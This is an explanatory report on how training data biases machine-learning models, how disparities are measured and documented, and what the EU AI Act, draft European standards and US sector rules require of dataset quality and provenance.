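# Data quality and provenance for detecting and correcting bias in machine learning

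## How training data makes a model biased

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from past records. For example, a lender supplies records of old loans, with each borrower's details and whether that borrower repaid. The program uses them to fit a model, a function that predicts from a new applicant's details whether that applicant will repay. The old records are the training data, the details are the features, and the outcome the model learns to predict is the label. Because nobody writes the rule by hand, a fault in the records can become a fault in the rule without anyone intending it.

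Bias here means a systematic difference in how data or a model represents or treats groups of people, and the word usually implies harm. Disparity is a narrower term for a measured gap between groups in a model's decisions or errors. A sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age, defines the groups. A group defined by two or more attributes together, such as non-white women, is called intersectional.

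The common diagnosis of "biased data" is not very useful on its own, because the remedy depends on the source of the bias. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces because it was trained on too few images of women, and it improves when she collects more. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable job candidates. He also collects many more records of women, but his model doesn't improve because its labels are human ratings of the candidates, and the new ratings are biased in the same way.

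Suresh and Guttag formalize this with a sampling function, *s*, which determines which people end up in the dataset. Two measurement functions, *r* and *t*, turn those people's true features and true outcomes into the recorded ones. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *r* or *t*, so it helps only if the measurements were sound. Anyone who wants to fix a biased model must therefore first find out where the bias entered.

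### Where bias enters

A model's life cycle consists of data collection, labelling, preparation, training, testing, deployment and retraining, but some bias exists before any of these stages. Historical bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the values people want a model to carry forward, and it remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, but that doesn't settle whether it would have been acceptable. Google changed its results to show a higher share of women.

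Representation bias arises during data collection when the data holds too few examples from some part of the population that the model will serve. About 45% of the 1.2 million labelled images in ImageNet came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the photographs came from Pakistan or India. Proportional sampling does not fully solve the problem. Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish (2020) point out in *Responsible Data Management* that a training set with 0.2% Native Americans may match the population exactly and still have so few records of them that a system treats the group as outliers.

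Measurement bias also arises during collection, from the choice of what to record about each person. The quantity of interest often cannot be measured directly, so the data contains a substitute, called a proxy, such as arrests in place of crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, the same conduct leads to more arrests there, and the proxy overstates crime among its residents. Random error in a label tends to average out as records accumulate, but error that consistently skews in one direction for one group remains.

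Label bias is measurement bias in the label, the value a model is trained to predict. Suresh and Guttag treat it as a type of measurement bias, but it deserves its own name because a model that reproduces biased labels will score well when tested against them. For example, "diagnosed with the condition" is a biased label for "has the condition" if doctors miss it more often in women, as they do for some conditions with self-reported pain as a symptom. Stoyanovich and colleagues quote an example from hiring, in which a résumé-screening company found that its model treated the name Jared and a history of high-school lacrosse as strong signs of success at work.

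Preparation is the cleaning, joining, filtering and encoding that turns raw records into data a program can learn from. It can introduce bias even when the raw records were sound. For example, if 500 men and 500 women fill in a job application form with an optional question on gender, and 50 men and 200 women leave it blank, the file shows 450 men and 300 women. A common repair, mode imputation, fills each blank with the most frequent recorded value. All 250 blanks become "male", so the prepared data shows 700 men and 300 women. Filters do similar damage less visibly. Some pipelines replace each name with a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word, and drop the records for which no embedding exists. Records with rare non-Western names are the most likely to be dropped. People can argue over whether historical bias calls for a technical correction, but Stoyanovich and colleagues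 see no such ambiguity about bias that the builders' own systems introduced.

Balanced data does not prevent all the biases that arise in training, testing and deployment. A single model can fit badly when the same feature means different things in different groups, which Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. For example, HbA1c, the blood marker doctors use to monitor diabetes, varies with ethnicity and gender in complex ways. Evaluation bias arises when the test data has the same gaps as the training data. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two standard face datasets, Adience and IJB-A, so a commercial system could perform badly on them with little effect on its overall score. Deployment bias arises when a model is used for a task other than the one it was built for, as when courts use a score meant to predict reoffending to decide the length of a sentence.

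Feedback bias arises when a model's decisions influence which events people record, so that the data used to retrain it partly reflects its own earlier decisions. If a factory watches one group of workers more closely, it will log more of their mistakes, which then seem to justify watching them even more closely. Similarly, a lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refuses.

### What data quality, provenance and lineage can reveal

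Data quality depends on what the data is used for. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) takes as its baseline Wang and Strong's 1996 definition of data quality as "fitness for use". For example, a complete and accurate log of arrests is good data for planning how many cells a police station needs, but poor data for predicting who will commit a crime.

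People judge whether data are fit for use on dimensions such as accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness. Several of these are easy to compute for each group, and doing so can expose real problems. In *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran common error detectors over five datasets from census, finance and health sources and found more missing values among historically disadvantaged groups. They did not find enough evidence of a similar general pattern for outliers or suspected label errors. Passing such checks is only weak evidence that the data are fit for use, because most automated checks compare a record with a format or with other records, and seldom with the person it describes. For example, a manager's unfair performance rating passes if it is present, in range and consistent with that manager's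 other ratings.

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who collected it, for what purpose and under what rights. Lineage is the record of what happened to the data between its source and the model. Usage varies, and Gopinath and colleagues include transformations under provenance, but the two records help answer different questions about bias. From provenance, the engineer with the hiring model would have learned that his label was somebody's opinion. An analyst could learn that a health survey was run through a smartphone app, and so probably missed older and poorer people, though not how many. With lineage, the analyst could find the imputation step that recorded 200 women as men, provided someone had counted each group before and after each step.

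One practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues that "any data without lineage is not trustable". That seems right, but data with a perfect lineage can still be untrustworthy, because it may have come from a biased rating.

Stoyanovich and colleagues compare data to a mirror. From the reflection alone, nobody can tell whether it is a distorted image of a fair world, a faithful image of an unfair one, or some mixture of the two. Information from outside the dataset helps to tell these apart. They cite work by Lum and Isaac on Oakland, California, where two areas with non-white and low-income populations had 200 times more drug arrests than other areas. Estimates based on a 2011 national survey, however, showed drug users spread almost evenly across the city, apart from differences in population density. Without these estimates and some knowledge of how police patrol, there would be no grounds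 to suspect that the arrest data were distorted.

### Measuring a disparity

Disparities in a model's decisions can be measured by counting the decisions of each type. Each decision falls into one of four cells, depending on the model's prediction and the recorded outcome. The following table uses invented data and assumes that the outcomes for refused applicants are known, which no real lender can assume.

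| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): approved, would repay | 400 | 90 |
| False positives (FP): approved, would default | 100 | 30 |
| False negatives (FN): refused, would have repaid | 100 | 60 |
| True negatives (TN): refused, would have defaulted | 400 | 320 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 500 |

Four widely used measures are calculated from these counts. Each of the three differences is the privileged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's, following the definitions that Guha and colleagues use.

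| Measure | Rate compared | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | Approval rate: (TP + FP) / all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 120/500 = 24% | 26 points |
| Impact ratio | Approval rate, B divided by A | 50% | 24% | 0.48 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Recall: TP / (TP + FN) | 400/500 = 80% | 90/150 = 60% | 20 points |
| Predictive parity difference | Precision: TP / (TP + FP) | 400/500 = 80% | 90/120 = 75% | 5 points |

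Demographic parity and the impact ratio depend only on who gets a loan, not on the recorded outcome. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay; the lender turns away one in five of them in group A and two in five in group B. Predictive parity compares the share of approved applicants in each group who were good risks. The model comes close to predictive parity, but its impact ratio shows a large gap between the groups.

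The difference and the ratio of the same two rates can also give different impressions. Approval rates of 2% and 1% are only one point apart, but their ratio is 0.50. Rates of 98% and 79% are 19 points apart, but their ratio of 0.81 looks closer to parity.

The usual threshold for the ratio is 0.8, from the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines that date from 1978. As EEOC (2024) words it (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces federal law on job discrimination), federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this into a formula for computer scientists. With X = 1 for the majority group and X = 0 for the minority, a dataset shows disparate impact if

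Pr(selected | X = 0) / Pr(selected | X = 1) ≤ 0.8.

The formula is cruder than the guideline because it compares each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest rate, and because it leaves out statistical significance, as Feldman and colleagues acknowledge. Under the guideline, a smaller gap may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. For example, if an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but hiring two more women would erase the gap. A low ratio also does not settle the legal question, because an employer can defend a procedure by showing that it is job-related and that the business needs it.

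The rule's official status is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion in which its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) found that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The commission plans to withdraw the guidelines. Its timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would not repeal Title VII, so private plaintiffs could still sue under it. The rule was written for hiring and has only ever applied to lending by analogy, and 0.8 is best treated as a conventional threshold for looking more closely.

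### Why the measures conflict

In the lending table, 50% of group A would repay but only 30% of group B. Because of that difference alone, approval rate, precision and recall cannot all be equal across the two groups if the model approves at least some good risks. In any group, approval rate times precision equals repayment rate times recall, because both products are the share of all applicants who are true positives. If the other three measures were equal across the groups, the repayment rates would have to be equal too. If the lender approves half of group B, to match group A, it approves 250 people, of whom at most 150 would repay, so precision cannot exceed 60%, against 80% in group A. If it instead raises recall and precision in group B to 80%, it approves 150 people, or 30%, and the impact ratio is 0.60. A model that made no mistakes would have the same impact ratio. The calculation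 doesn't determine which outcome is better, and the parties have different priorities. Guha and colleagues observe that the bank cares about precision, because bad loans cost it money, while a borrower who would repay cares about recall.

The choice also depends on how much one trusts the label. Equal opportunity and predictive parity both treat the recorded outcome as correct. If group B's 30% is partly an artefact of how defaults were recorded, both measures will be wrong too. Demographic parity avoids this error, but it assumes that the groups do not differ, which is implausible when, say, a hospital sets priorities among patients of different ages. It also requires a certain number of approvals without specifying who should be approved.

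A team that doesn't choose a fairness measure in advance can end up choosing one based on the results. When Guha and colleagues automatically repaired suspected label errors, the repair was very likely to improve fairness as measured by equal opportunity and to worsen it as measured by predictive parity.

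## What laws and standards require of the data

Most discrimination law regulates decisions without specifying what data a model used to make them can learn from. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the data directly. Its data rules cover AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. This means a bank that builds a scoring model for its own loans is a provider.

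Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets the rules for data. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it. The Omnibus moved the permission to use special-category data for bias testing into a new Article 4a, but did not change the three paragraphs on what the data must be like. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by a law firm, gives the wording now in force.

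### Eight practices

Paragraph 2 lists eight practices that a provider must apply to its training, validation and test data. (Developers use validation data to tune a model and test data to check it independently at the end.) Article 10 does not prescribe a document for any of these practices, so the last column of this table is an interpretation, using a lender's credit-scoring model as the example.

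| Point | Practice | What the lender could produce |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | A note on why the model predicts default within two years, and why it uses some features and not others |
| (b) | Collection, origin and, for personal data, original purpose | A record for each source, such as branch applications or a credit bureau's file, with dates and the purpose customers were given |
| (c) | Preparation, including labelling, cleaning and aggregation | The steps in order, with a count of each group before and after |
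| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | A statement that "default" means 90 days in arrears, with reasons for treating that as failure to repay |
| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability | Numbers of applicants and defaults in each group, set against the numbers needed to estimate error rates |
| (f) | Examination for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination | Disparities by group on test data, and an analysis of how past refusals shaped the records |
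| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | A log of each correction tried, with results before and after |
| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | A list of gaps, such as missing outcomes for refused applicants, with a plan for each |

Point (d) is the one that applies to label bias. In Suresh and Guttag's example, an engineer trained a hiring model on human ratings. Point (d) would have required him to write down his assumption that the ratings measured suitability. He could still have made that assumption, but a reviewer could see it and challenge it.

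Point (f) does not name a fairness measure, so a lender could compare recall across groups, find a small gap and never compare approval rates. Article 9, on risk management, limits this freedom somewhat. It requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, so they cannot choose them after seeing which ones the model passes.

### Quality criteria without numbers

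Under paragraph 3, the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The provider judges all this against the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", where applicable for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. To show that its data qualify, a provider would need at least:

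- an explanation of how each dataset bears on the purpose
- a comparison between the people in the data and the people the system will serve
- missing-value rates for each field and group
- an error rate for each group, from a sample of records checked against the original documents.

The article sets no threshold for any of these criteria. "Sufficiently representative" could mean that each group's share of the data matches its share of the population, or that the data holds enough records of each group for the model to work on that group. The two readings conflict for very small groups, as in Stoyanovich and colleagues' example of Native Americans. The sentence on statistical properties seems to favour the second reading, since it refers to the groups the system will be used on. No court has ruled on the question, because the article does not apply yet.

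The phrase "to the best extent possible" makes completeness and accuracy partly a matter of effort. A file missing 5% of incomes might comply if the lender could not obtain them, while a file missing 1% might not if the lender's branches had the figures. Paragraph 3 does not specify how much a provider must spend. A careful provider would record what it tried and why it stopped.

Requiring data to be free of errors is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because error checks seldom catch an unfair rating. Only points (d) and (f) of paragraph 2 are likely to lead a provider to find one. Cleaning can even worsen bias, as it did on one fairness measure in Guha and colleagues' tests, so a provider who cleans data to satisfy paragraph 3 should repeat the examination under point (f) afterwards.

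A provider may meet the criteria with a combination of datasets, which helps when one source lacks some group. But the sources may differ in other ways besides whom they cover. Suppose a lender with too few records of older borrowers adds some from a second bank, which counts a loan as defaulted when it is 30 days overdue instead of 90. The combined file has enough older people, but they appear to default more often than they would under the lender's own definition.

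Paragraph 4 requires the data to account for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to operate, as far as the intended purpose requires. A lender that trained its model on salaried city workers and means to use it in a farming region would have to compare the two populations, including how seasonal income affects missed payments. It would then have to add local data or justify leaving it out. A provider can reduce this work by describing the intended purpose narrowly, but only to a degree, because Article 9 also requires it to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

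Some systems use rules that people wrote and no trained model. For those, the same paragraphs apply only to the test data.

### Documentation, logs and feedback loops

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training sets, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and how it was labelled and cleaned. The annex also covers the test data, the metrics and any potentially discriminatory impacts. Smaller companies may use a simplified form that the Commission has to devise. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

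The public cannot see this file, and the duty to publish a summary of training data applies instead to providers of general-purpose models. Customers receive instructions for use, which must cover performance for specific groups and information about the datasets only "when appropriate". Providers of credit and hiring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so outsiders might never read the file unless an authority requests it.

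Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. They cover the system's operation, while the technical documentation covers how the training data was prepared. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a credit model's logs could comply without containing the information needed to compare groups.

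Providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Six months is short for credit, where a default may come years after the decision. If the lender deletes its logs before then, it cannot match the model's predictions with what borrowers later did. Banks keep logs under financial services law, which may require longer retention.

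Under Article 15(4), the provider of a system that continues to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs, and must mitigate any such feedback loops. This wording clearly covers a model that updates itself from each day's decisions. It less clearly covers a model that a lender retrains once a year on the loans it approved, although the same loop occurs there. Article 10(2)(f) partly fills this gap by calling for particular attention to bias where outputs influence future inputs, whether or not the system learns continuously.

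### When the duties apply

The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original general date was 2 August 2026. In the Omnibus recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

A provider that lawfully marketed at least one unit of a system before the relevant date may go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The recital on this exemption does not mention retraining, which leaves open whether retraining counts as such a change. This matters to lenders because few of them keep a scoring model fixed for long.

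Parts of Article 10 may never fully apply to medical devices and some other products. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements there.

### How a standard comes to count as compliance

The Act gives no numbers, so providers will look for them in technical standards. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing these at the European Commission's request, in a joint committee called JTC 21. A standard written at such a request is harmonised once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow it then have a presumption of conformity, which means, according to the Commission's request, that authorities must presume a system built to the standard meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

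The committee writes a draft standard, and the Commission assesses whether it is fit for harmonisation. National standards bodies then comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry.

Standards are voluntary, but under Article 17, a provider who does not apply one in full must document how it will meet the requirements by other means. A provider who follows a harmonised standard on datasets would not have to work out and defend its own reading of "sufficiently representative".

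EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the one standard to have completed the process so far. It initially failed its vote and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission published the reference on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers an organisation's procedures, so a company could follow it and still lack any agreed test of whether its data are representative.

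### The standards on datasets and bias

That test should come from prEN 18284, a draft European standard on the quality and governance of datasets. ETUC describes it as defining metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which are almost exactly the criteria in Article 10(3). *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a set of slides by the working group's convenor (Davenport, 2025), lists the draft's chapters as of June 2025. There were separate chapters on raw data and on annotations such as labels, and others on planning, releasing, maintaining and retiring datasets. A chapter on use included the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably means that test records should not repeat the training records in slightly different form.

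Its companion, prEN 18283, covers bias. The 2025 outline began with how bias shows itself and how to manage it, then turned to how to assess it in datasets and how to measure it. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" next to the entry on measures of bias. Separate chapters covered reducing bias in raw data and annotations, and reducing the impact of bias that remains.

Neither the draft standard on bias nor the one on datasets had become a harmonised standard by late 2026. The working group had aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June, but *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, still listed them as under development in July. The bias standard now seems to be ahead. DIN, Germany's standards body, offers a draft of it dated November 2026, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), which suggests that public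 consultation has begun or is close. DIN's project entry for the dataset standard, *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, showed no such draft when it was copied in August.

The reference to EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal more than eight months after the standard's enquiry closed. If the enquiry on the bias standard closes in early 2027 and the remaining steps take as long, its reference would appear in the autumn, shortly before the duties begin in December. The dataset standard could well miss that date. Providers should probably plan to justify their own thresholds, at least at first.

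In the meantime they can use the international series ISO/IEC 5259, on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 1 gives an overview, terms and examples (CEN, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1*, 2025). Part 2 defines data quality measures. Part 3 contains requirements and guidance for managing data quality (CEN, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, 2025), and Part 4 describes a process framework for organisations of any type or size (CEN, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*, 2025). Part 5 covers governance. Part 6, on visualising the results of data quality measures, was under ballot in February 2026.

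These documents can help a provider structure its evidence, but following them brings no presumption of conformity. The same is true of a European technical report that adapts the ISO measures, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*. Standard measures also do not set acceptable thresholds. A lender can use a completeness measure to find that 4% of its income fields are empty, but it still has to decide whether 4% is acceptable.

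### Who should decide what is fair enough

Critics object to leaving such decisions to standards bodies. EU product law rests on a division of labour in which political institutions decide what a product must achieve and standards bodies supply technical solutions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argues that the AI Act breaks this division and in effect delegates political decisions to standards bodies. The article *Standardised bias?* makes the same objection about bias in particular. Engineers have no special authority to decide how large a gap in error rates between two ethnic groups a society should tolerate.

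The scope of the bias standard gives the objection some support. According to DIN, it includes bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Article 10(2)(f), by contrast, covers bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not the provider objects to it. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, which may resolve this difference. A provider would still be unwise to assume that a disparity falls outside the law because its own specification allows it.

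The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the EU's ombudsman about a lack of transparency and the influence of large technology companies in the standards committee (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Draft standards are confidential while work on them continues. In May 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for her inquiry team to meet the Commission to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness.

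In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission says that it reviews each standard before publishing the reference to it. EU courts have also held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must check them. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

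This reply addresses the worry that nobody supervises the committee, but does less about who decides, because the Act gives the Commission no figure to check a standard against. If the standard leaves the threshold open, each provider will set its own, which is hardly more democratic. A committee's threshold would at least be the same for everyone and easier to contest than hundreds of private ones.

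### American rules in medicine, credit and hiring

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 10. Its rules differ by field, and most govern what developers disclose or the outcomes of decisions. The federal rules in medicine and credit were all in draft or under revision at the start of 2026, so they may have changed since.

US oversight of medical devices comes closest to the European approach. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many devices before sale, issued draft guidance on devices that contain AI. It recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected, cleaned and annotated their data, how they kept training and test data apart, and how well the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends reporting performance by subgroup. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but an FDA reviewer can ask for missing evidence before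 a device reaches patients, whereas a European hiring system may get no outside review before it is used.

A separate federal rule covers the software that hospitals use for health records. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users information about the predictive tools they supply with it. This includes the criteria for including patients in the training data, the demographic variables in that data, and its relevance to the setting where the tool will be used. The rule does not set a quality standard for the data. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the disclosure requirement.

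In credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and other attributes. Regulation B, which implements the act, set a data requirement long before modern machine learning. A lender may use age as a factor in a scoring system only if the system is statistically sound, and even then may not count old age against an applicant. The system must be based on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period, and the lender must revalidate it periodically. These rules address the data's relevance and timeliness but do not require the lender to check the data for each racial group. Outside mortgages, the regulation generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race.

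Lenders have had a reason to look for disparities because regulators long treated unjustified disparate impact as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the Act's rules, Regulation B, proposed to drop that interpretation. Under the proposal, intentional discrimination would remain illegal, but a lender whose poor data led it to refuse more good borrowers in one group than in others would face much less legal risk under the Act.

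Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, audits of automated hiring tools need to cover only the tools' results. An employer who screens candidates with such a tool must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together, comparing each group with the most-selected one. Local Law 144 is a city law, so the planned withdrawal of the federal hiring guidelines would not repeal it.

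The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit also does not have to cover the training data. A tool that learned from biased ratings can therefore be audited without anyone asking where its labels came from.

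## Recording where the data came from

An auditor who asks where a hiring tool's labels came from will need a written record, because nobody can identify a model's sources from the finished model. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a review of 95 publications on the data behind language models, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note that a model's parameters do not, by default, link back to the data that shaped them. Someone therefore has to write the record before training, preferably while the people who collected the data can still explain it.

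### What the record must hold

A provenance record is useful in a bias test if each entry gives the tester something to check. An entry like "Job applications, 2021 to 2023" gives the tester very little to check. The tester also needs to know who could have applied, how and why the company collected the applications, and who is missing. The record should also cover who labelled the data and under what instructions, and what the applicants agreed to.

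Werder, Ramesh and Zhang, in *Establishing Data Provenance for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe ten ways in which a dataset's origins or preparation can bias a model. For example, a diagnostic tool trained on images from the newest CT scanners may do badly on images from older ones. If poorer patients tend to go to hospitals with older machines, the tool may do worse for them, and a record of the equipment would help a tester find the cause. They also cite a model for detecting hip fractures that had learned which scanner took the image and whether staff had marked it as urgent. Reusing data can cause problems too, since images good enough for spotting a stroke may be too poor for finding new signs of disease. These examples don't show how much a good record improves fairness in practice.

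The following record describes an invented dataset, which a retail chain wants to use to train a model that ranks applicants for store-manager jobs.

| Field | Sample entry | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Source population | 8,200 people who applied online to one chain in northern England | Compare their age, sex and region with those of the people the model will rank |
| Dates and method | March 2021 to June 2023; web form, then a video interview | Count who dropped out between form and interview, by group |
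| Original purpose | Filling current vacancies, not predicting performance | Compare the ratings with the later performance of those hired |
| Who is missing | About 900 people who applied on paper; everyone who answered "no" to "Can you work full time?" | Test the model on a sample of paper applications; estimate how many carers the question removed |
| Labellers | 14 area managers; one rating per applicant, except for 656 applicants with two | Compare managers' scores, and how often two managers disagree about members of each group |
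| Instructions to labellers | "Rate from 1 to 5 how well this person would fit your team" | Rate a sample again on job-related criteria and see whether the gap between groups shrinks |
| Consent and licence | Privacy notice mentions recruitment only; internal use | Establish whether the chain may train on the file or show it to an outside auditor |

The entry on people missing from the data usually takes the most work, because the file holds no trace of them. In this example, about one person applied on paper for every nine in the file. Checking the file for blanks or errors would not reveal this, so someone has to ask the staff who ran the recruitment.

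The exact wording of the instructions also matters. A manager asked to rate "fit" can mark people down for being unlike the current team, and a summary such as "managers rated suitability" would hide this.

### Five formats

Several organisations have published formats for such records. The best known is the datasheet for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018. The idea came from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. The creators write answers to questions about each stage of the dataset's creation and use. *AI Training DataBrief*, a briefing for Virginia's legislature, lists these stages as motivation, composition, collection, preparation and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. It also describes data statements, a related format for text, which adds the variety of language and the annotators' demographics.

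Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in 2024, describes a dataset in a form that software can read. An extension adds fields for responsible AI. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its provenance standards the same year, mainly for businesses that buy and exchange data. The table compares what the datasheet and the first versions of these two formats have for each entry in the sample record.

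| Entry | Datasheet | Croissant with responsible-AI fields | Data and Trust Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source population | Questions on the population behind the sample, and on subgroups such as age and sex | No dedicated field, but free text on collection and limitations | Geographical origin only |
| Dates and method | Both | Both | Both |
| Original purpose | Why the creators made the dataset | Recommended uses | Intended use |
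| Who is missing | Why the sample is unrepresentative, if it is | Free text on missing data and known biases | No field |
| Labellers and instructions | How the data got its labels, with no separate question on instructions | Labelling protocol, annotators' demographics, labels per item | No field |
| Consent and licence | Both | Licence, and any sensitive personal information | Licence, and where to find consent documents |

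The Data and Trust Alliance's fields help a company decide whether it may use a dataset, but provide little information about whom a model trained on it would treat badly. For the retail chain, a complete entry in this format would leave out the paper applicants, the managers and the word "fit". Croissant has the best fields for labels. Its main weakness is that most of the relevant fields take free text. A program can check that the labelling protocol field isn't empty, but it would accept an entry as vague as "managers followed guidelines".

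PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a vocabulary for describing the history of data rather than a form to fill in. Its three basic types are entities (such as a file), activities (such as an interview round), and agents (such as a manager). Relations between them can link a training file to the spreadsheet it was derived from, the activity that generated the spreadsheet, and the people responsible. PROV has no field for excluded groups or consent, although users can add these details. It is better suited to tracing individual records through data preparation.

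The STANDING Together recommendations apply to health data and address differences between groups. Alderman and colleagues published them in 2024 with input from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Some of the 29 recommendations are for people who compile datasets, and the rest are for people who use them. Compilers should report which groups the data covers, how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and which groups are missing and why. Users should then check whether a model performs differently across those groups. Using a dataset's documentation to guide testing in this way is useful well beyond medicine.

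A team can combine these. It could write the datasheet first, since that takes the most thought, then copy the answers into Croissant so that software can search them, and borrow the questions about missing groups from STANDING Together.

### How completely people fill them in

Most records have large gaps. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere, audits the datasets used to train language models. MIT Sloan describes its method as tracing each dataset from its origin through its creation to its use. In an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, first released in 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. By checking the original sources, the team cut the share with no known licence to around 30%. Much of the missing information existed but had been lost when people copied or combined datasets.

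A licence is usually one line of text, so a hosting page that omits it probably won't include the instructions given to annotators either. The audit also found that nearly all the dataset creators worked in the global north. According to MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, one of the researchers thought people were close to deluding themselves about how diverse these datasets are. The group has since built a tool that produces a short provenance card for each dataset it has audited.

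A larger audit in 2025, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that barred commercial use. A dataset's licence may therefore not reliably show what rights apply to its contents. The number of languages and countries covered had grown since 2013, but relative measures of how well datasets represented different regions and languages had not improved significantly.

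On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing datasets and models, creators can describe a dataset on a page called a dataset card. Yang, Liang and Zou analysed 7,433 of these cards in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had every section the site suggests, compared with 7.9% among datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for use, which covers biases and limitations, had the least text.

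Popular datasets may be better documented because they tend to have better-funded creators and more people asking questions, so the difference by popularity doesn't show that good documentation attracts users. Someone who needs an obscure dataset because it covers a neglected group will probably have to do much of the documentation themselves.

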